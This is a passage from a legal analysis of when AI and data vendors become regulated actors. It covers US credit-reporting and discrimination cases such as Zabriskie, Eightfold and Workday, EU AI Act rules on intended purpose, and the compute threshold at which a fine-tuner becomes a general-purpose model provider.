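| Marketing | Recruiters' tab and hiring keywords | Landlord and employment keywords | Law enforcement, fraud prevention and identity checks |
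| Known customers | Recruiters and background screeners | Buyers who wanted to screen tenants and employees | Mainly government agencies and law enforcement |
| Controls | No steps to stop existing users | No reasonable procedures to limit who obtained reports | Vetting, training and renewed promises |
| Response to breaches | Left existing recruiters' access in place | Similar conduct continued after a 2014 settlement | Investigated reports and closed some accounts |

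A disclaimer should name the excluded use and reach the person who might be tempted by it. A recruiter learns very little from "For information only" but is much less likely to miss "Do not use this report to decide whom to interview" when it appears before each search.

Marketing includes keywords, customer stories, sales calls and special prices as well as advertisements. A sustained campaign for the excluded use should normally be enough to disregard the disclaimer, because the firm has asked customers to do what it forbids. A single careless advertisement should count for less if the firm withdraws it and the rest of its conduct is consistent with the disclaimer.

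If a customer of a people-search service is a recruitment agency, the firm providing the service has to find out what the agency uses it for. The agency might be checking the identity of its own suppliers, which would be outside the Act. But if the firm has many such customers and has never asked what they are doing, it is hard to believe that it doesn't expect them to look up applicants.

Controls make a breach harder to commit or easier to notice. For software, the best control may be the product's design. A firm that does not want customers to rank job applicants could remove the ranking function, which would do more to prevent this than a promise in a contract.

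How a firm responds to breaches of its own limit shows whether it takes that limit seriously. A low number of breaches proves little unless someone has been looking for them. Thomson Reuters had to explain 46 reports, but a company with no compliance office could have claimed to have none.

Firm B's terms forbid using its applicant-ranking tool in hiring. B passes the first step but fails soon afterwards, because it markets the tool to recruiters and the rankings have little other use. Strict monitoring would not change this result, since B would have to close the account of almost every customer who used the product as designed.

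Firm D is a harder case. It sells an AI system that summarises and compares documents, markets it to engineers and accountants, and forbids its use on job applications in its terms. If one employer uploads a batch of CVs and asks whom to interview, D should not become responsible for a hiring product. But if D's support staff learn that dozens of employers are doing this and D keeps renewing their subscriptions, the ban should no longer shield D from that responsibility.

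The last two steps are difficult for open-weight developers. Firm A can write a clear licence and market its model carefully, but it cannot vet people who download the weights or close their accounts. A chose a form of release that made these controls impossible, and excusing it from them would give a written limit more force when the developer is less able to enforce it. It is fairer to count A's licence as some evidence of its purpose, but give it less weight than Thomson Reuters earned through its controls.

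### Intended purpose under the EU draft guidelines

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is classified as high-risk can also depend on the purpose its provider intends. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers systems with many possible uses. If a provider presents such a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or general presentation promote it. Limits should be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials".

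If D's website promised help for "every department" and showed a personnel manager comparing CVs, its system would be high-risk under paragraph 12, despite the ban in its terms. If D instead excluded recruitment in its instructions, contracts, advertisements and technical documents, the system would normally stay outside the high-risk class. An employer that used it to rank applicants anyway might take on a provider's duties because it had changed the system's purpose.

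Paragraph 12 covers the first two steps of the test, wording and marketing, but not vetting, monitoring or the provider's response to breaches. It is therefore easier to satisfy than *Kidd* for a firm with consistent documents and no controls. But it is stricter in that a broadly marketed system can become high-risk because its provider did not exclude a use, whereas silence alone would not make an American firm a consumer reporting agency.

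DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The law firm thinks it "may set a high bar", because many providers already advertise general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

Providers can also object that paragraph 12 conflicts with the text of the AI Act. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose, but paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what the provider intended, which could turn predictable misuse into an intended use. The paragraph is compatible with the Act if foreseeability matters only when the provider's materials are silent or inconsistent. If D has consistently excluded recruitment, an employer who ignores the exclusion is misusing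 the system, even if that was predictable.

The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, so it may still change or drop paragraph 12. The final guidelines will not be binding either, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### The opt-out in Article 25(2)

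When another firm turns an existing system into a high-risk one, that firm becomes the provider and the initial provider must normally cooperate with it. The last subparagraph of Article 25(2) lifts this duty if the initial provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendments to the European Commission's consolidated text clarified that the exemption covers both cooperation and handing over documents.

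A new firm can also become the provider by putting its own name on a system that is already high-risk, or by substantially modifying one. Those systems were high-risk before the new firm acted, so the exemption for initial providers that forbid changing their systems into high-risk ones should not apply.

The wording also disapplies the whole of paragraph 2, including the sentence under which the initial provider stops being the provider. On a literal reading, a firm that used the opt-out would remain a provider alongside the new one. That can hardly be the aim, since the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documents. The legislature could have avoided the problem by disapplying only the cooperation duty.

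The subparagraph does not define "clearly specified". A sentence in the instructions might be enough, even if the provider has no controls and knows that customers ignore it. Footnote 6 of the draft high-risk guidelines announces separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify the term.

### Excluding the EU market

A developer can also use a statement to avoid becoming the provider of a general-purpose AI model, under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). This applies when the developer first supplies its model to another firm outside the EU, and that firm builds the model into a system and sells the system in the EU.

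For example, a Canadian developer might license a model to a Brazilian company, which uses it in a chatbot and sells the chatbot in Spain. The Canadian developer is normally the model's provider. But if it has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other firms' systems, the Brazilian company becomes the provider.

This is partly fair, because the Brazilian company ignored the restriction and earns the revenue from Spain. But the company may struggle to carry out the duties. A model provider must document how it trained and tested the model and publish a summary of the training content, and the Brazilian company did neither the training nor the testing. A fine-tuner that becomes a model provider has these duties only for its own modification, but paragraph 59 doesn't limit the integrator's duties in this way.

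A developer that first supplies its model to a downstream firm in the EU cannot use the exclusion. It is also unclear how much a developer must do to make an exclusion "unequivocal". If the Canadian developer bans EU use in its contract but helps the Brazilian company translate the chatbot into Spanish for customers in Madrid, the ban would have no effect under the five-step test. The Commission's guidelines do not mention marketing or controls at this point.

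### Where the EU provisions conflict

Paragraph 12 restricts disclaimers because they can shift duties away from the provider that designed and promoted the system. Article 25(2) and the market exclusion let a provider rely on a clear statement, which leaves a downstream firm with more duties or less help in meeting them. Only paragraph 12 expressly requires the statement to match the provider's other materials.

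This matters if D's terms ban use in recruitment but D advertises to personnel departments. Under paragraph 12 its system is already high-risk, so D has a provider's duties from the start and the opt-out has no effect. D could reply that the guidelines are not binding, whereas Article 25(2) is law and requires only a clear specification, which its terms contain. The Commission could address this argument in its Article 25 guidelines by explaining that a specification is not clear if the provider's marketing contradicts it.

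The provisions fit together better when D's materials are consistent, but then the same statement both keeps D's system outside the high-risk class and frees D from telling a new provider about known failures. Suppose D has found that its system undervalues CVs with long career breaks. An employer that adapts the system for hiring would have to discover this for itself, and the system would undervalue those applicants' CVs until it did.

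Restricting how a model is used can also conflict with keeping an open-source exemption. Under the guidelines on general-purpose models, Firm A keeps its exemption only if its licence lets people use the model without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing under similar conditions. A licence that bans use in hiring or in the EU would not qualify. If Firm A adds such a ban to show that it takes a risk seriously, it can lose an exemption that a developer with no ban would keep.

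### Why clear limits deserve some legal effect

A general tool has more uses than its supplier can test. If D had to comply with the rules for hiring, credit, education and policing because customers might use its system for any of them, it would either pay for assessments that almost nobody needed or stop selling the system. With a limit on use, D can test for the purposes it supports, and customers know which uses it does not support. The limit also places responsibility on the firm that chooses the risky use. DLA Piper sees this as the basic approach of the draft guidelines.

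Giving no legal effect to any limit could also hurt legitimate users. CLEAR's subscribers include insurance claims departments, and, as *Yang* shows, the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not allow companies to supply a consumer report for checking an insurance claim. If all CLEAR reports were consumer reports, Thomson Reuters would have to stop serving those customers. Suppliers would also have less reason to pay for controls if those controls could never change their legal position. *Kidd* gives companies a reason to vet their customers, and because a disclaimer alone is not enough, they have little reason to rely only on one.

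Kidd's case is the best argument against relying too heavily on disclaimers. Thomson Reuters clearly banned the use of its records for employment decisions and had a careful system for enforcing the ban, but Kidd still lost a job because of a false record. The controls were good evidence that the company had not intended that use, but they did not make the record accurate.

A legislature could deal with both problems by separating the duties. A limit that passes all five steps could free a supplier from testing and certifying its product for the excluded use. The supplier would still have to correct errors once someone reported them and disclose any failures it already knew about. D would then have to tell the employer about the career breaks, which would take little work because it has already found the problem.

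## Telling a tool supplier from a regulated actor

A firm that relies on a disclaimer tries to limit what customers do with its product. A software company can instead accept that its customers are doing something the law regulates, but argue that they do it themselves and that it only supplies the tool. On this view, the company is no more involved in rejecting a job applicant than a calculator maker is in preparing a customer's accounts.

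FTC staff treated companies that sell software for merging credit files as tool suppliers rather than regulated actors. That view is easier to accept for a spreadsheet, whose maker never sees the figures or sets the lending criteria, than for a product that collects information about a person, applies criteria its maker chose and returns a recommendation.

### Fannie Mae and a foreclosure that never happened

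The most direct test of the defence was *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The association, known as Fannie Mae, is a government-sponsored entity that buys mortgages from lenders. Its public Selling Guide explains which loans it will buy. Lenders can check a loan against the guide by hand or with Fannie Mae's software, Desktop Underwriter.

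A lender using Desktop Underwriter enters details of the borrower and the property, and can import a credit report it has bought from a credit bureau. The software analyses this information and returns a five- or six-page document on whether the loan is eligible for purchase. Nobody at Fannie Mae takes part in producing an individual document.

In 2008 Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold a home for less than they owed on it, and their lender accepted the price in settlement. Fannie Mae would not buy a loan to someone who had made such a "short sale" in the past two years or had a foreclosure in the past seven. The couple waited two years and then tried to refinance their current mortgage. Three of the eight documents that lenders obtained from Desktop Underwriter reported a foreclosure that had never happened. Two lenders refused the loan, although Kristin Zabriskie had told them about the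 short sale.

The mistake came from a rule in the software. Credit bureaus used numerical codes for how borrowers had paid their debts, but they had no code for a short sale and did not use the existing codes consistently. Three entries for the Zabriskies carried code 9, with remarks that the creditor had accepted the sale. Fannie Mae had programmed Desktop Underwriter to report a foreclosure, or a similar surrender of the home, whenever it found code 9, regardless of the remarks.

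The Zabriskies sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires consumer reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. The trial court ruled that Fannie Mae was such an agency. A jury awarded the couple $30,000, and the court added about $721,000 for their legal fees and costs. The appeals court reversed by two votes to one.

Judge Wallace, writing the majority's first opinion in January 2019, reasoned that a party engages in assembling information only if it does the assembling, and that the lenders did it here. They typed in the borrower's details, ordered and paid for the credit reports, and decided whether and when to run the analysis. Fannie Mae wrote and updated the code and stored backups of the files, which he did not consider assembling or evaluating. The Zabriskies' lawyer had conceded that Google or Microsoft would not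 have become an agency by creating the same program, and the majority saw no reason to treat Fannie Mae differently.

The couple also pointed to the licence agreement, under which Fannie Mae obtained credit data "as Licensee's agent", but another clause described the lender as the one requesting and analysing the data. The majority found the agreement inconsistent at best, and gave little weight to a company's description of its own role. That is the right way to apply a functional definition, but here it helped the company, whose own words suggested that it was doing the regulated act.

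The court has since replaced this reasoning, so lawyers should be careful about citing it. The Zabriskies asked for a rehearing, and in October 2019 the panel refused but amended its opinion. The Ninth Circuit now assumed "without deciding" that Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information. Fannie Mae won only because it did not do so to supply consumer reports. Its purpose was to tell lenders whether it would buy their loans, even if some lenders also used the answer to decide whether to lend at all.

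The Zabriskies argued that purpose should depend on the result. They cited the same court's earlier case on California's foie gras ban, which read "for the purpose of enlarging the bird's liver" as an objective description of force-feeding. The majority replied that force-feeding is a process and cannot intend anything, whereas the Fair Credit Reporting Act refers to a person's purpose. It followed *Kidd* in requiring specific intent. It also thought Congress had designed Fannie Mae to deal with lenders, not borrowers, so duties to explain files to individual borrowers would not fit.

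### The dissent's laser measurer

Judge Lasnik disagreed on both points. Desktop Underwriter fetched the credit data and analysed it on Fannie Mae's network, which lenders could reach only through Fannie Mae's website or another company's connected system. The bureaus paid Fannie Mae $1 for each report that passed through, plus a monthly connection fee. Lasnik concluded that lenders were subscribing to a service. The FTC staff's view on software sellers came from a 1997 letter that assumed the seller had no further connection with the information, but Fannie Mae used the results to decide which loans to buy.

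Lasnik compared the software to a laser measurer. A customer who buys the device and points it at a gap does the measuring. He saw Fannie Mae as more like a company that lets the customer choose the gap, then points the laser itself, records the distance and advises whether it is suitable.

Lenders could not reproduce the analysis by hand either. The Selling Guide listed the factors to consider, but Fannie Mae's private algorithms combined them in a way the guide did not explain. Fannie Mae required lenders to give certain guarantees about loans they assessed themselves, but waived these when they relied on Desktop Underwriter. The waiver suggested to Lasnik that Fannie Mae was doing the assessment.

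As evidence of the software's purpose, Lasnik pointed to its three possible recommendations. "Approve/Eligible" meant an acceptable risk that Fannie Mae could buy, "Approve/Ineligible" meant an acceptable risk that it could not buy, and "Refer with Caution" meant the loan did not meet its standards. Two recommendations would have been enough if Fannie Mae only wanted to tell lenders what it would buy. An approval for a loan it would not buy is useful mainly to a lender deciding whether to make the loan anyway.

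The majority and the dissent also disagreed about whether the software had added anything. The majority held that the word "foreclosure" only meant that a bureau had supplied a certain code. But a lender reading it would have thought the borrower had been through a foreclosure, which was false and which no bureau had reported. The dissent is more convincing on this point. It is also more convincing on who evaluated the information, because the lenders chose when to run the analysis but not the rule about code 9. In 2013 Fannie Mae changed the software to recognise short sales and to let lenders tell it to disregard a mistaken foreclosure.

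The reasoning in the January opinion would have protected most AI companies, because their customers usually supply some information and decide when to run the model. The reasoning in the October opinion instead protects a company that has a separate purpose for its analysis, as Fannie Mae did. Firm B sells rankings of job applicants to help employers choose, and does not plan to hire anyone itself.

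### Public Data's claim to be a publisher

A company that reworks other people's records may argue that it is only passing them on. Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from certain claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. Websites that sell background reports have used it against claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. As Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* explains, these websites argue that they are online services, not consumer reporting agencies, and that they merely organise public data from third parties.

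A federal appeals court first considered this argument in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data*. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Rules Communications Decency Act Did Not Protect Data Aggregator* (2022), the defendant, Public Data, buys and collects records such as court filings and assembles them into reports that employers can buy on its website. The plaintiffs brought four claims, and the trial court held that section 230 barred them all.

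The Fourth Circuit (2022) reversed. Judge Richardson wrote that the section "is not a license to do whatever one wants online" and covers only certain claims about specific information that another party provided. Two of the claims alleged that Public Data itself had failed to do things the Act required, such as giving people copies of their files and getting employers to certify that they would follow the Act. Those duties did not depend on treating the company as a publisher.

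The other two claims concerned the contents of the reports. The plaintiffs alleged that Public Data removed details of how criminal charges had ended and substituted its own brief summaries. If so, the company had materially contributed to making the reports misleading and could not attribute that to the courts that supplied the records. At this stage, the judges had to assume that these allegations were true. They ruled on immunity and did not decide whether Public Data was a consumer reporting agency.

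*Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the decision does extensive damage to section 230 and seems to overwrite core parts of *Zeran v. AOL*, the leading case on the section. But Goldman accepts that many provisions of the Fair Credit Reporting Act are about how to run a consumer reporting agency, and that liability under them may not depend on third-party content. He expected the Supreme Court to do greater damage in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but in 2023 the Court decided that case without interpreting section 230.

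The reasoning on the second pair of claims could apply to language models. If a screening product summarizes a court file as "charged with theft in 2019" without mentioning the acquittal, its supplier can't easily argue that the court provided that wording. The supplier would have a stronger argument if the product displayed the original record.

### Eightfold's score from 0 to 5

Earlier lawsuits over hiring software mostly concerned discrimination and transparency. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* as a more direct attempt to treat an AI system's score as a consumer report. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed the case in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and it is now before the federal court for Northern California as No. 3:26-cv-1768.

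Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through a web address that included "eightfold.ai/careers", but was not interviewed. She and Bhaumik allege that they did not receive the notices the Act requires before an employer obtains a consumer report, or a chance to see and correct what Eightfold had produced.

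Kistler and Bhaumik allege in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) that Eightfold combines an applicant's CV with the employer's records, professional information from sites such as LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, and Eightfold's database of other applicants. They also allege that it collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet and device activity. They say it uses this data to draw inferences about a person's behaviour, intelligence and aptitudes. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

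The main output is a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. According to a post by one of Eightfold's engineers, which the complaint quotes, the system works in three stages:

1. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's profile, and can recognise that two jobs with different titles need similar skills.
2. Other models calculate features such as overlap in skills, fit with the seniority of the job, and resemblance to the hiring manager and to successful employees.
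3. A final model combines these features into a prediction, based on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

Employers can then sort applicants by score. The complaint alleges that they typically read only the applications near the top.

The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold meets each part of the definition because it is paid, regularly gathers and evaluates information about people, and sells the result to employers who use it to decide whom to hire. They say it should therefore have obtained certifications from those employers and let applicants see and dispute their reports. They seek to represent a class. Damages for wilful violations of the Act run from $100 to $1,000 each, so one wilful violation for each of a million applicants would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

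Eightfold replied in April 2026 that it makes software that employers build into their own personnel systems for internal use. It argued that the Act does not apply to software that analyses information applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it compiles no dossiers from third-party sources and sells no reports. It wrote in its brief that the Act "does not cover every party or software that touches consumer information" (quoted in MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

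If Eightfold added information about Kistler from outside her application, it did what an ordinary background-screening company does. The complaint offers some evidence that the system can do this, citing Eightfold's privacy policy, patent and sales materials. It has less evidence that the system did so for Kistler's own applications. The plaintiffs plead that part "upon information and belief" because they have not seen the reports about them.

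If Eightfold used only what Kistler and PayPal supplied, the case would be closer to the FTC staff's example of a software seller. The statute could still apply, because it covers assembling *or* evaluating, and a score for how well someone suits a job looks like an evaluation of that person. Eightfold's best defense may be its own description of the Match Score, which the plaintiffs quote, as a match with the employer's requirements for the position and not a free-standing score for the candidate.

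The third kind is information about other people that Eightfold used to train its models. Federal guidance from 2024, since withdrawn, suggested that collecting data for this purpose could count as assembling, as Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) explains. This is the plaintiffs' most ambitious argument, because a model trained on a million careers does not necessarily contain a file on any one of those people, let alone Kistler. But the complaint also alleges that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to assess them for other jobs. If one employer's applications affect the scores that another employer buys, the service is hard to describe as "internal use."

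TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that a ruling for the plaintiffs would stretch developers' responsibility, and that legislators should settle the matter. A court cannot redesign a credit-reporting law to suit AI, but it can apply the law's existing definition to new technology without extending it, because that definition depends on conduct. The plaintiffs would still have to prove what the system does.

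### Workday as its customers' agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the same kind of product under a different law. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against older, disabled and Black applicants. Federal discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, and Workday argued that it was none of these.

Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, rejected Mobley's first theory in January 2024, holding that he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. Mobley then amended his complaint to argue that Workday was an agent or an indirect employer, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. In July 2024, Lin let the case continue on the agent theory.

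The ruling depended on Mobley's allegation that Workday's customers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. Employers traditionally decide for themselves which applicants to reject and which to interview. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes Lin's distinction between applying an employer's criteria "in a rote way" and taking part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Seyfarth's account of the order notes that spreadsheets and email systems are not agents because nobody has delegated responsibility to them.

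Lin's test defines a tool better than the Ninth Circuit's first attempt did. An employer that sorts applicants in a spreadsheet by years of experience has chosen the criterion and can see its effect, while one that receives a list of recommended candidates from a trained model may know neither the criteria nor their effect. Applying the test still requires evidence about the product, because a company can market simple keyword matching as artificial intelligence.

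Mobley lost on some points in the U.S. District Court's 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Lin held that he had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way, and also rejected his claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination under California law.

On 22 June 2026 Lin granted part of another motion by Workday but kept claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The California claims can include applicants who live outside the state because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its tools from its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin found that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Workday "participated in alleged misconduct" (MLex, *US judge finds Workday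 must face Calif. discrimination claims*, 2026). Lin also rejected an argument that Workday could not be liable if the employer using its software would not be, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

In the June order, the court treated operating the software as Workday's own conduct, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the customer acts when it uses a tool. But in both orders the court decided only whether Mobley's allegations could support a claim, so Workday can still dispute how its products work and whether they discriminate.

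A vendor also has to be careful about using the same argument in credit-reporting and discrimination cases. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a vendor can help itself by claiming that its software merely processes a customer's information on the customer's behalf. A Pennsylvania court accepted a similar argument from the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac, although a later court criticised the reasoning. Under discrimination law, however, acting on the customer's behalf makes the vendor an agent. Eightfold could therefore win its Fair Credit Reporting Act case by describing its work in a way that would help an applicant sue it for discrimination.

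### Five factual questions

These cases involve different statutes, but they depend on similar facts, which a regulator can establish before deciding what to call the vendor.

*Who chooses the data?* If a vendor adds outside information about an applicant, that is strong evidence that the vendor is assembling the information. Public Data decided which records to buy, whereas lenders ordered the credit reports that went into Desktop Underwriter. A vendor that chooses only the training data has less influence over any one person's file, but it still affects how the system treats everyone.

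Holding applicants' data is one reason to treat a vendor as a regulated actor. A vendor that keeps applications can combine them, reuse them or lose them in a security breach, and it can also show applicants what it holds. Storing an encrypted backup that the vendor cannot read should count for much less than keeping a searchable database.

The customer and the vendor often both set the criteria. An employer might ask for five years of sales experience, while the vendor's model determines whether running a market stall counts. The useful test is whether the customer can see and change the rule that produced the result. The Zabriskies' lenders could neither see nor change the code 9 rule, which caused the harm.

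*Who runs the system?* This depends on more than who clicks the button. C's employees might start every ranking while B's servers compute it and B's engineers can change the model overnight. The majority's first opinion in *Zabriskie* emphasised who clicked the button, while the dissent emphasised whose servers ran the system.

Whether a vendor sees its system's output helps distinguish a tool supplier from a regulated actor. A vendor that sees rankings from hundreds of employers can notice that the system rarely recommends applicants over 50, which a single employer might attribute to chance. A vendor that relies on the output for its own business, as Fannie Mae did, is also hard to describe as only a tool supplier.

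No single answer should settle the matter, but the criteria should count most when the complaint is about a wrong or unfair assessment. When the complaint is about privacy, who chose and held the data matters more.

### Firm B's software, installed and hosted

Suppose B sells its applicant-ranking tool in two forms. In the first, employer C installs the software on its own computers, and B has no access to it afterwards. In the second, C uploads applications to B's website and reads the rankings there. Both forms use the same model, and B adds no outside information about applicants in either.

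| Question | Installed at C | Hosted by B |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data? | C chooses the applications, and B chose the fine-tuning data | Same |
| Who holds the applications? | C | B, and C if it keeps copies |
| Who sets the criteria? | C describes the job, and B's model decides how well each applicant fits | Same |
| Who runs the system? | C | B, at C's request |
| Who sees the rankings? | C | C, and B if it stores or inspects them |

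In the installed version, B has a reasonable defence under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because it resembles the software seller in the FTC staff's example, who has no further connection with the information. An applicant could reply that the staff had in mind software that merges credit files, whereas B's software contains B's own judgments about what makes a good employee. The objection is fair, but no appeals court has adopted it.

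The hosted version looks much more like the service in Lasnik's dissent, except that B does not rely on the results itself. B could still argue that it is processing C's own files for C. That argument would be harder to make if B kept an applicant's details and used them when that person applied to another customer.

The agent theory in *Mobley* could cover either version, because C delegates the first round of rejections to B's model in both. It fits the hosted service better, because an agent usually has a continuing relationship with the employer it acts for, and it is a stretch to say that B is still acting for C years after selling C a copy. In the EU, B would be the provider in both cases, because the definition does not depend on whose computers run the system. The draft definition for fine-tuners would also cover both, although a drafter should state that remote access counts as supply.

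Whether B hosts the model or customers download it should affect some of B's duties, but not whether B is regulated at all. If the model treats part-time work as unemployment, it will rank the same applicants too low wherever it runs. B chose the fine-tuning data and could have tested for the problem before selling anything. A law that covered only the hosted version would also be easy to avoid, because B could send customers the same model as a download. B would then lose the ability to see how it performed.

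After that, the two versions warrant different treatment. With the hosted service, B can give applicants a copy of their data, investigate a disputed ranking and correct the model for every customer at once. With the installed version, C has the files, and B can only publish a correction and urge customers to install it. The installed version is also better for privacy because fewer companies hold the applications, and it would make no sense to require B to collect them just to answer applicants' requests.

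Some products will not fit either column. B might install the model on C's computers but have it download updates every night and send back the rankings for quality control. B would see the output and control the model without holding the applications, and its duties should reflect that even if the contract calls the product "installed software". C might instead write its own scoring rules, such as two points for a relevant degree and one for each year of experience, and use B's software only to add up the points. B would then have a good claim to be supplying a tool, even if the software ran on B's server.

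## Deciding when a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

Under the EU AI Act, Firm B is the provider of its recruitment system whether it hosts the software or installs it on a customer's computers. But B also altered Firm A's model. If the result counts as a new general-purpose model, B takes on a model provider's duties as well as a system provider's. According to the Act's preamble, developers can fine-tune one model into another, but the Act doesn't set the point at which this happens. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, suggests ways to deal with this uncertainty by contract.

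### The one-third test

In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission proposed treating a fine-tuner, or "downstream modifier", as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic (large-scale) risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

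The Commission expects a modification of that size to involve a lot of new data and to change the model enough to matter to customers and regulators. It also thinks the original developers of the most capable models can't reasonably foresee how such a change would affect the risks. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same text takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for firms that fine-tune large models.

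Suppose A trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of that is about 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP. To exceed it, B would have to train the model on more than 2.3 trillion tokens. A fine-tune on 20 billion tokens, a large dataset for a recruitment tool, uses 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 0.3% of the original compute.

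The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so B can compare its tokens with A's. This partly defeats the Commission's aim of treating models of different sizes equally. One model in the guidelines' annex has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A fine-tuner would need 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold for that model, about five times as many as for A's model, which is over 100 times larger. As developers train on more text, the same fine-tune becomes less likely to reach the threshold.

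The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so B should include only those. Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the good ones. For ordinary models, the Commission includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which may leave out the compute used to generate the attempts.

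The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. If B's and A's figures are off by up to that much in opposite directions, a calculated share of 33% could mean a true share anywhere from 18% to 62%.

B may not know how much compute A used. If B can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- For an ordinary general-purpose model, the line is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.
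- For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A's model is ordinary, so the fallback threshold is about 29 times lower than the one B would face if it knew A's figure.

| B's fine-tuning data | Compute | Share of A's training | Does B cross the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.3% | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.4% | Only if it can't find out or estimate A's compute |
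| 2.4 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 34% | Yes |

Under the middle row, B has a good reason to ask A for the number, and A can create extra duties for its customers by not disclosing it.

### Duties on each side of the line

The one-third test applies only to firms other than A. The Commission treats A's model as the same model whatever A does to it after the main training run, however much compute A uses. Orrick's summary of the guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), lists this among the main clarifications. The same rule covers contractors working on A's behalf.

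The asymmetry usually does little harm, because A is already a provider and has to keep its documentation up to date. But it does affect when duties apply. If A's model is old enough to have until August 2027 to comply, that grace period covers the model throughout its lifecycle, so A could double the model's training in 2026 and keep the extra time. If B did the same, it would be the provider of a new model and would have duties immediately.

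For an ordinary model, those duties would be light and would cover only B's own changes. B would add its modifications to the technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of that data. If B were based outside the EU, it would also need an EU representative. These duties would not require B to test for dangerous behaviour or repair weakened safeguards.

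A fine-tuner that changes a model with systemic risk enough to become a provider takes on the full set of provider obligations. The Commission presumes that the modified model is also among the most capable. The fine-tuner must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

The two thresholds leave a gap. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with a further 2 × 10^24. The combined total is above the 10^25 mark for systemic risk, but the second firm has used only 22% of the original compute. Judged by compute alone, neither firm owes the systemic-risk duties. California's frontier AI law deals with this by adding the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning to the compute used to train the model it started from.

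The Commission could still argue that the second firm had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator and each case needs its own assessment. But in its Q&A on the guidelines, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A fine-tuner that read this would reasonably conclude that it would not become a provider if it used less. Neither the guidelines nor the Q&A is binding, so a court could take a different view.

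### Whether compute tracks risk

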